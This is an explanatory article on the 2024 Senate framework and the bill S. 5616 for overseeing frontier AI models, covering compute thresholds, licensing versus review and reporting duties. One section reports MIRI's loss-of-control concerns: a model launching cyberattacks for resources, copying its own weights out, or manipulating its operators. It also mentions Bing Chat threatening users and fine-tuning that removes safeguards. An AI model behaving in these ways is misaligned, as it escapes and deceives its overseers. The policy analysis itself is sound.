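# The 2024 Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework for extreme AI risks and the bill that followed it

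## The two proposals and the ideas they rest on

The Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks is a two-page proposal for federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published it on April 16, 2024. It would have required developers to notify the government before training such a model and obtain a license before releasing it. Eight months later, the same senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill developed from the framework, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616), but neither proposal became law. In place of the framework's notice and license requirements, the bill would have given a new office in the Commerce Department the power to review a model before release and to prohibit its release.

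### Frontier models and training compute

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set them through training, in which computers repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of text and other data, measure the errors in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It appeals to policymakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

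"Frontier model" is a loose name for the most advanced models of the moment. The senators defined it more precisely by counting only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organization RAND, described that amount as several times more than any earlier system had needed in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He also explained how such a model reaches the public. The developer first trains it on thousands of advanced chips in one place, which costs millions of dollars and would soon cost billions. The developer then either offers the model through an internet service that it controls or publishes the whole thing online. Publishing the parameters so that anyone can run or alter the model is called an open-weight release (the senators' documents say "open source").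 Alstott told the subcommittee that after such a release, nobody can really stop the model from spreading. This is why both proposals focus so heavily on the period before release.

### Notification, license, and review with power to prohibit

The two proposals differ most in the legal form of control they use.

If the town requires *notification*, the resident writes to the town hall and holds the party. Officials can plan for the traffic, but this requirement gives them no power to refuse, and whether they reply has no legal effect.

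If the town requires a *license*, the party is unlawful until officials grant permission. If they leave the application unread until July, the party cannot legally go ahead, just as if they had refused.

Under *review with power to prohibit*, the party is lawful unless officials forbid it. The resident gives notice, the town hall may look into the plan, and the party can go ahead on Saturday if officials haven't prohibited it by then. The town may add a waiting period, a fixed number of days after the notice during which the street must stay open, to give officials time to object.

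Licensing and review can allow the same projects when officials are quick and competent. When officials are slow, short of staff or unsure, licensing holds up harmless projects along with dangerous ones, which burdens applicants with delays, while review lets both go ahead, which exposes the public to the risk. This was a practical concern for AI from the start because few people in government could judge an advanced model.

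### The hearing of September 2023

Other senators had proposed licensing AI developers before Romney, Reed, Moran and King took up the idea. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The outline from Blumenthal's office was far broader than what Romney and his colleagues would propose. It also covered lawsuits over privacy and civil rights, labels for AI-generated fakes and limits on AI for children.

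A Senate subcommittee on emerging threats held the hearing that their bill later cited on September 19, 2023. Hassan chaired the hearing, and Romney was the senior Republican. Romney (2023), in *Opening Statement*, asked the witnesses in writing whether the United States should consider a licensing regime for the most advanced models, who should issue the licenses and who should need one. In person, he said that when he weighed his hopes and fears about AI, "the frightening side has the edge, at least in my own thinking", according to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

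Alstott came closest to proposing a design. He called for oversight of hardware, training and release, and suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold about six weeks before President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure. He wanted an independent assessment of frontier models, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Assessors would review the plan before training, test the model at intervals during training and examine it again before release. A model that failed could be blocked from further development as well as from release. He said most uses of AI already had a responsible agency, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars, but he knew of none with clear authority over an AI that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed".

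Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained that the gap had opened with the arrival of general-purpose AI. Earlier systems each did one job, such as recognizing cats after learning from pictures of them, and existing regulators could handle those. A general-purpose model learns from nearly the entire internet and can answer questions about medicine, money or the design of a nuclear submarine, so it falls under no particular regulator. Allen also warned that the government had a significant shortage of experts in both AI and biosecurity.

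The third witness, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was less sure about the danger itself. He said the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low, and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott disagreed. He thought missing knowledge had been the last real obstacle to biological weapons, because a pandemic needs no rare material comparable to the fissile material in a nuclear bomb. RAND was then running an experiment that compared teams with and without AI on planning a biological attack, but Alstott could not discuss the results. The bill's findings accurately record that the subcommittee "heard testimony" about extreme risks from advanced models, though the subcommittee also heard doubts.

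Murdick also described a license for users, which he compared to a driving license. A person would qualify to use a certain type of model by learning when to trust its output. Both Senate proposals instead put their main duties on developers.

Senator James Lankford asked what "responsible AI" was supposed to mean. Alstott replied that the phrase was as empty as "responsible rocket ships" until someone named the harm, as regulators do when they approve launches that point away from people's houses. He suggested starting with national security and public safety, where Americans with different values mostly agree. Romney said he understood about half of the recommendations and thought it unrealistic to expect senators to work out the safeguards stage by stage and write them into a bill. He said a chief executive would put someone in charge and have that person hire the experts. The December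 2024 bill similarly named the dangers, created an official to deal with them, and left that official to design the test and issue most of the standards.

Much else discussed that afternoon appears in neither proposal. Allen had spoken about cheap armed drones and forged video. Hassan hoped for computer hardware that would run only fundamentally safe AI, and Murdick answered that he knew of no clear way to build it.

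### From the letter to the bill

In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. A later president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and the senators wanted Congress to consider a permanent framework. They made their case in an April 16, 2024 letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group: Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Senator Angus King's office published the full text in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

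The letter relied on the September hearing and on a second one that month, where Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory testified that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. In response to Murdick's objection, the senators conceded that a dedicated person, particularly one with training, could already find much of the dangerous information online. But they worried about a single tool that gathered it all and answered simple questions from people with no expertise. Their argument therefore depends on how much a model adds to what a determined amateur could do without it, and the bill later made that comparison part of its test.

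The senators described the letter as "an attempt to start a dialogue", and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also reported that the framework was not yet formal legislation. Senator Jack Reed's office invited public comments by May 17 in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The working group released its own roadmap for AI policy on May 15, two days before that deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the loss of human control over AI, was among those that responded on the last day. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the initiative and asked the senators to cover loss of control too.

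Romney, a Republican, introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, with Moran, also a Republican, the Democrats Reed and Hassan, and King, an independent. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. That Congress had about two weeks left, too little time for any committee to take up a new regulatory statute, as the sponsors must have known. Romney offered the text as a starting point for Congress and "the incoming administration". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress".

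The bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025, and Romney, its lead sponsor, retired from the Senate the same month. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists the bill's introduction as the only action, and no reintroduction is known. Other senators have since considered different approaches. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* describes a bipartisan 2025 proposal to place the testing of advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (September 2026) reported a debate over letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

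Meanwhile, the executive branch has acted without such a statute. According to ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, the Trump administration in June 2026 effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful class of models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back a release. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. If that is right, officials have already been choosing between a license and a review case by case.

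### What the sponsors wanted

The sponsors nearly always stated two aims together. The first was to protect against a short list of catastrophic threats. In April the list covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and in December they added radiological weapons. Their letter mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but they left those issues to other legislation. The second aim was to keep the American lead in AI. The sponsors wrote in the letter that the industry had to be able to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". They also insisted that new rules must not "bar new entrants".

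Between April and December the emphasis moved toward the second aim. The framework's title refers to extreme risks, while the bill's refers to American dominance. In April Romney saw enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large"; of these, the December statement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, mentions only national security. In that statement Moran said the bill followed feedback from the technology industry, government and others. He did not say who had asked for what, so the reasons for dropping the license can only be inferred. The change is consistent with sponsors trying to make a safety measure acceptable to the industry and a new administration.

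### The two documents in outline

The framework proposed oversight at three stages. At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers are. At the development stage, developers would notify an oversight body before training, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. Alstott had suggested that the government be able to halt development at this point, but the framework called only for notice. At the deployment stage, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license that set how widely it could share the model. The senators listed four options for the oversight agency but did not choose one. The full text is in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. The entry mistakenly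 labels the framework "enacted", but it was a discussion paper and Congress never voted on it.

The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), settled the choice of agency by creating an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Owners of the largest data centers would report the facilities' locations, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would verify their foreign customers. Developers would follow standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. Before releasing a model, developers would run a test designed by the Office, a "take-home test" in the words of Senator Maggie Hassan's office, and submit the results with a written notice. They could release the model without permission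 unless the Under Secretary opened a review and prohibited the release because the risks to national security remained too high. The sponsors spoke of "a presumption of approval" and likened the process to the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

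## Which models and which dangers are covered

Almost every duty that the bill places on AI developers depends on its definition of a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model". If a model falls outside that definition, its developer can train and release it without following the bill's standards, running its test or notifying anyone. The framework uses a similar definition. Both proposals also limit oversight to a short list of dangers, so neither would give the government power to act on a covered model that is dangerous in some other way.

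### The definition of a covered model

The framework covered models that met two conditions (U.S. Senate, 2024). The model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, a figure the senators took from Executive Order 14110. It also had to be either general-purpose, meaning "able to complete a variety of downstream tasks", or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The bill kept both conditions and added that the model must be accessible to users in the United States.

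The bill also widened the category of specialist models. The U.S. Senate text includes any model that a developer designs for output about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear work or cyber capabilities. A model that only helped crop scientists read plant genomes would fit that description. But few if any specialist models meet the compute condition, so in practice the definition covers general-purpose models. In 2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, looked for biology models trained with even 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and found none that a developer had publicly disclosed. A specialist tool for designing proteins or viruses would therefore fall outside the bill, however useful it was to someone building a weapon.

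A developer can work out roughly where a planned model will fall. For language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs for each parameter, for every token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) produce the model's prediction, and about four more calculate how the parameter should change.

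Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 9.9 × 10^25, operations, and the bill does not cover the model. With 34 trillion tokens, training takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, and the bill covers the model if it meets the other conditions. The two models would probably not differ noticeably in what they can do. A developer could therefore avoid the bill by stopping training 3% earlier.

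The bill refers to the "total quantity of compute power" used in training but does not say what the total includes. Developers now often use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Depending on the answer, the same small model could fall well below the threshold or well above it. The Under Secretary could issue regulations to implement the bill's oversight section, but the definitions are in a different section, so a court might have had to decide what counts.

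### Models that Americans can use

The bill covers a model only if it is "accessible to users in the United States." Read literally, this condition undermines the rest of the bill, because a model would not be covered until its release, and the developer would have no duty to test it before then.

The sponsors cannot have intended this, because two of the bill's provisions assume that a covered model can exist before outsiders use it. The definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model, and the red-teaming standards apply during training. A court could also rely on the phrase "a type of artificial intelligence model" and ask whether the model is of a type that Americans will be able to use. That reading would preserve the review before release, since a developer that gives notice has shown that it intends to provide access. It would be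 less useful for applying the duties during training, when the developer may not have decided whether to release the model, and a model that a company uses only internally might never qualify. Adding "or intended to be accessible" would have removed most of the doubt.

The same condition extends the bill to foreign developers. Under the bill, a "person" is any individual or entity of any nationality. The term "foreign person" matters only for the checks that chip sellers and cloud companies would make on their customers. A Chinese company that offered Americans a large enough model would therefore have to run the government's test and send notice, just as an American company would, unless it kept American users out.

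Enforcing this abroad would be difficult. The Attorney General could go to a US district court, but a company with no staff or assets in the country could ignore the ruling. Once a foreign developer posts an open-weight model's parameters online, Americans can download them whatever the Under Secretary decides. The bill would not clearly stop an American website from hosting the file either. It defines "deploy" as an action by a model's developer to release, sell or otherwise provide access to the model outside its own custody, and a website that only hosts another company's model is not its developer.

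The compute threshold may also exclude some foreign models. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, no Chinese model is estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations. By October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber abilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If Z.ai trained it with less than 10^26 operations, the bill would not cover it, regardless of its hacking ability.

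### Anyone who fine-tunes is a developer

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on a small set of data, to change how it behaves. Under the bill, a person who "fine-tunes" a covered model counts as a developer of that model. The bill sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning and makes no exception for individuals or small organizations.

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model above the threshold and trains it overnight on its own discharge notes becomes a frontier AI developer. It must follow the standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity and report to the Office on how it has done so, even though the cybersecurity standards exist to protect parameters that anyone can already download. Giving the adjusted model to a second hospital counts as deployment, so the first hospital must run the government's test and send a written notice beforehand. It would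 have none of these duties if it used the model unchanged.

Fine-tuning deserves some attention because it can remove a model's safeguards. In its full comment letter on the framework, MIRI (2024) warned that developers often use fine-tuning to make a model safer, and that others can undo this "quickly and cheaply" by fine-tuning it further. MIRI concluded that the government should judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards of this kind. A law that exempted all fine-tuning would let someone remove them and publish the resulting model without telling anyone.

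Even so, the bill's definition is much wider than this concern requires, and it is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' promise not to "bar new entrants". The European Union has considered a narrower rule. According to Epoch AI's account of the 2025 discussions, the EU's AI Act would cover a fine-tuned version separately only if the changes significantly altered the model's risk. The bill could have used a similar test. Without one, its burden would fall mostly on law-abiding companies and researchers, since a person who deliberately removes safeguards is unlikely to notify the Commerce Department.

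### How many models exceed the threshold

The senators repeatedly stressed that they were regulating future models. The framework covered only the most advanced models "developed in the future", and in December 2024 Senator Maggie Hassan's office described the covered models as "still yet to be developed". That was accurate as far as anyone outside the companies could tell, but it soon changed. The first model that Epoch estimates at more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, two months after the senators introduced the bill.

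Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Only two have numerical estimates above 10^26, but several others have no numerical estimate. The table shows some of the largest and one Chinese model for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Yes |
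| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Uncertain |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but still in training | No |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision | Probably not |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combined trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of new models each year to project how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations. The median projection was about 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, the cautious scenario gave about 10 models and the aggressive one about 80. These figures count each large training run once, but the bill also treats fine-tuners as developers, so it could apply to far more organizations than the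 projection suggests.

The largest training runs have grown more slowly than that projection might suggest. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips and to companies finding cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would use at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 AI chips he thought OpenAI had at the start of 2025. He did not expect anyone to complete the main training of a model on that scale until 2027.

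The bill might not have covered GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model. If the table's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold. That estimate may be too low, because Epoch later put the cost of training GPT-4.5 only slightly below that of Grok 4. Only OpenAI knows the true figure. The Office would have been in a similar position to other outsiders at first, because the bill required data center owners to report only who owned a facility and where it was.

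### The case against a compute threshold

GPT-5 illustrates the main objection to compute thresholds, that the link between training compute and ability keeps changing. MIRI told the senators that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25. Peter Barnett, one of the two contacts on MIRI's letter, has since collected estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold drop each year. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that if the requirement kept falling until one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become impossible.

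Part of the recent change comes from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training. Epoch found that until about September 2024, most developers of language models used roughly a hundred times as much compute on main training as on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason step by step then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer that had needed $200 million of main training and $2 million of post-training could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on main training and the same amount as before on post-training. The bill would count a tenth as much compute for the equally capable model.

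Developers can also build on earlier work through distillation, in which they train a small model on the output of a large one. By the formula above, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold, even if a much larger model had written all of the text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four methods of staying under a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs.

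That last method requires no additional training. A model can produce many answers and select the best, or reason at length before it replies. Ansari suggests that a system trained with 10^24 operations could in this way match one trained with 10^26. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the bill has no way to count the compute a model uses when answering. It also does not account for the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and access to other systems. Hooker, another critic whose work Ansari summarizes, argues that training compute has no stable relationship with risk.

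### The case for a compute threshold

The strongest reason to use compute is practical. Compute is roughly known in advance, and because it is a number, officials and companies have less room to argue about it than about whether a model is "dangerous". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as an indirect but objective measure that lets governments intervene early. Even MIRI, which hoped ability-based thresholds would eventually replace compute thresholds, accepted that they were not yet practical.

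A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can do training runs this large, and only once or twice a year. The rule is easy to understand and costs nothing for a start-up building its own small model.

Several of the researchers Ansari discusses would keep compute thresholds as a first screen and use tests of ability to decide what happens next. The bill works in much the same way, since passing 10^26 operations leads to a test and does not by itself block a release. If the screen catches a harmless model, the result is some paperwork and perhaps a delay. The more serious weakness is that the Under Secretary has no power to call in a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the bill has no remedy when the screen misses one.

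### Changing the threshold

Under the framework, the government would reevaluate the threshold regularly, and MIRI considered it essential that the regulator be able to "nimbly update this number". The bill did not grant that power. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, but the number would stay at 10^26 until Congress passed a new law. The definition begins "Except as provided in subparagraph (B)", as though that subparagraph could override it, but subparagraph (B) provides only for recommendations. The EU's AI Act does include a procedure for updating its threshold, though no automatic formula, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

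It is also unclear whether the number should rise or fall. MIRI wanted it to fall, because each year a developer needs less compute to build a model with the same dangerous abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that it will rise, so that it continues to affect only a few companies. Epoch likewise warned that regulators would have to raise such a threshold or cope with many models.

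These positions reflect different aims. A threshold meant to catch every model that could help an amateur make a pathogen has to fall as training becomes cheaper, while one meant to single out only the newest and least understood models for examination has to rise as companies spend more. The sponsors seem to have wanted both. The Secretary's recommendations had to reflect what models could do to create the named risks, which points toward a lower number. But the sponsors' explanatory document, quoted in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), promised safeguards for "only the very largest and most advanced models", which points toward a higher one. Leaving the decision to Congress left this conflict unresolved, probably for years.

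Later proposals have moved away from compute as the only measure. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (2025) would combine thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending, and would exempt start-ups. The federal government's voluntary program no longer uses compute at all. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses this test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1, 2026, as the deadline for that definition.

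Such a test can catch a cheap, distilled model that a threshold of 10^26 would miss. But a developer cannot calculate the result in advance, and the public cannot check it. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted that the order does not explain which factors will decide whether a model qualifies or how much the government will publish. The test also covers only one of the bill's five dangers, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at virology would not qualify.

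### The named risks

The bill added only radiological threats to the framework's four dangers. An example is a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The framework probably omitted these threats by oversight. The senators' April letter, to which it was attached, described a test in which a language model produced instructions for a dirty bomb, and Executive Order 14110 had already included radiological risks.

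The bill confines the Office to these five dangers. The red-teaming standards "shall only address" ways to reduce them. The Under Secretary may not require developers to use the government's test to look for anything else, and can prohibit a release only after finding that a model poses insufficiently mitigated risks of these kinds to national security. The Office would have no grounds to stop a model because it was extraordinarily good at fraud or political manipulation, or because it could automate AI research. Barnett would restrain models that could automate AI research even if they were harmless in themselves, because they could be used to build dangerous successors.

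Of the risks on the list, cyber would have been the easiest for an Under Secretary to interpret broadly. The bill does not define a cyber risk, and almost any model that writes software well can also help someone find flaws in software.

### MIRI's objection about loss of control

All of these dangers, as the sponsors described them, begin with a person who wants to do harm. MIRI's main objection was that a model might cause a catastrophe without such a person, a danger it called "risk from model autonomy". Developers do not program a model's behavior line by line, and they understand little about how it works inside, so they cannot reliably predict what it will do in a new situation. MIRI's example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023 although Microsoft had neither wanted nor expected it to. The harm was minor, but MIRI argued that similar failures would matter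 much more in more capable systems that acted more independently.

According to the letter, such a system might launch a cyberattack to obtain resources, copy its own parameters to a less secure location, or deliberately manipulate the people operating it. MIRI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic already included risks of this kind in their safety policies and had committed to testing for them. The senators were therefore proposing to require less on this point than the two companies had voluntarily promised.

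MIRI made four requests that followed from this:

- Developers should have to test models for autonomy as well as for misuse.
- They should test during development as well as before release, because a model that causes harm by itself could do so during training or internal use.
- Cybersecurity standards should guard against a model that tries to get out, in addition to thieves who try to get in.
- The law should require outside audits of safety and security, since AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework".

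Experts can test for misuse by choosing a dangerous task and seeing whether a person can complete it with the model's help. To test for autonomy, evaluators have to establish the full range of what a model can do, and MIRI acknowledged in its letter that the science for this did not yet exist. MIRI saw that as a reason to do the research soon, but a skeptical senator could just as well have concluded that Congress should not require a test that nobody knows how to design.

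The bill adopted almost none of this. Its red-teaming standards apply during development, but only to the five named risks. It does not require outside audits, and its cybersecurity section covers the protection of parameters and other sensitive information but does not mention a model's own behavior. An autonomous cyberattack might still have fallen within the Office's powers, since the bill refers to models that pose cyber risks and does not specify that a human must direct them. Even then, the bill's test would have suited such an attack poorly, because it measured risk against what a person could do without the model. The bill does not obviously cover the other behaviors on MIRI's list, such as manipulating operators.

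ARI's endorsement of the bill looks too generous. When the senators introduced the bill, ARI said it would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of powerful models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, which is close to what worried MIRI. Neither "misalignment" nor "autonomy" appears in the bill. The closest it comes is defining red-teaming to include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but the same sentence ties that search to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. ARI was right about misuse, but the bill would have helped with misalignment only where a model's unintended behavior happened to create one of those five risks.

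### Why the sponsors kept the list short

The sponsors' letter described the framework as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. A short list of dangers makes the test shorter, which suited the sponsors' wish to spare American companies unnecessary burdens.

The senators did not explain in the letter or the December statement why they left out loss of control. Most likely, they thought of AI as a weapon that others might use. In KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*, Romney said the aim was to prevent "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI". The evidence in the letter is also mostly about misuse, including research on whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack. Romney's worries may have been broader. In June 2024, a few weeks after MIRI sent its comments,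 he told Roll Call that nobody had yet restricted uses of AI that could lead to "existential, or health, or other serious consequences".

The bill would also have required the Under Secretary to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence" and report to Congress, first within three years and then at least every two years. That study could have included loss of control, but the Office could not have required a test for it until Congress changed the law. Even if the bill had passed on the day the senators introduced it, the first report would not have been due until December 2027.

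## Notice before training and reports during development

Under the framework, developers would notify the oversight entity when developing a covered model "and prior to initiating training runs", according to the text AGORA reproduces. The senators left open whether developers would also report on their safeguards and security measures, writing only that developers "could be required to" do so.

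The bill made those reports compulsory but dropped the notice before training. The Under Secretary would have learned how developers were following the standards, but might not have known that a particular training run was about to start.

### What early notice is good for

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and preparing to test it properly can take as long. If a developer plans to train a model from January to April and an agency learns of this in December, the agency can spend the winter finding virologists with security clearances and writing test questions whose answers have never appeared online. If the agency doesn't find out until May, when the developer wants to start selling the model, it has to rush this work or reuse tests written for weaker models.

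Early notice also helps prevent theft. Parameters stolen before release are at least as useful to a thief as those stolen after, since the developer may not have finished adding safeguards. Officials who know about a training run in advance can ask how the developer will protect the model before training starts.

A notice before training covers models that a company never releases, which a check at release would miss. A company may train a model only for its own research, or train one for sale and then decide to keep it.

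The notice would not have let anyone stop a run, however. The framework set no waiting period, so a developer could have sent the notice one day and begun training the next. Officials could have asked the developer to wait but could not have required it. Even if they had been given the power to halt training, as Alstott had suggested, they would have known little before a run began beyond the planned training compute, perhaps the choice of data, and what the developer expected the model to do.

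Sixteen AI companies have made similar voluntary promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training", and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted bodies, including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question in its title, which the commitments leave open. The words "as appropriate" let each company answer that question for itself, which is the main argument for a legal duty.

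### The reports under Executive Order 14110

A duty of this kind already existed when the senators published the framework. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", powerful general-purpose models. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, who owned and held the models' parameters, how they protected the training and the parameters, and the results of red-teaming.

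The order was broader than either Senate proposal in two ways. It required red-teaming results to cover "the possibility for self-replication or propagation" by the model, which is part of the loss-of-control problem that the senators left out. It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. Neither Senate proposal included that threshold, which would have helped cover the small specialist models that both miss.

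Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers export controls. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), with the following procedure:

1. Every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July or October, a company would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months.
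2. The bureau would send questions about training plans, security, red-teaming results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

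This could have given the government almost six months' warning, but because notices were due quarterly, some could come after training had started. If a company decided on April 20 to start a run in June, its first notice would be due on July 15. The framework was stricter because it required notice before each run.

The reporting burden looks small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The rule also avoided the bill's problem with fine-tuning. It counted the operations in a company's own training run, so a hospital that fine-tuned someone else's very large model overnight would not have had to report anything.

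Some critics objected anyway. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed the reliance on compute thresholds. A more basic objection concerned the president's authority. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, called parts of the order "a significant overreach". It argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production problems, and that Congress had not written it to regulate AI.

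The Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base, so the bureau justified its questions in terms of military supply. It argued that defense companies would build AI models into their products, and that the government therefore needed to know who was making the models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could disable them. A list of planned training runs fits that purpose fairly well, but asking whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons fits less easily. The bureau argued that the defense industry also had to prepare for enemies who used such models.

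President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. A letter to Congress from the White House (2025) confirms the revocation. Commerce had not yet finalized its rule.

The senators' bill, introduced a month earlier, did not require developers to give notice before training. Even if Congress had passed it at once, the revocation would still have ended the only federal requirement to report a planned run. There were good reasons to put that requirement in a statute, which would have survived the change of president and ended the argument about the Defense Production Act.

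### What the bill requires instead

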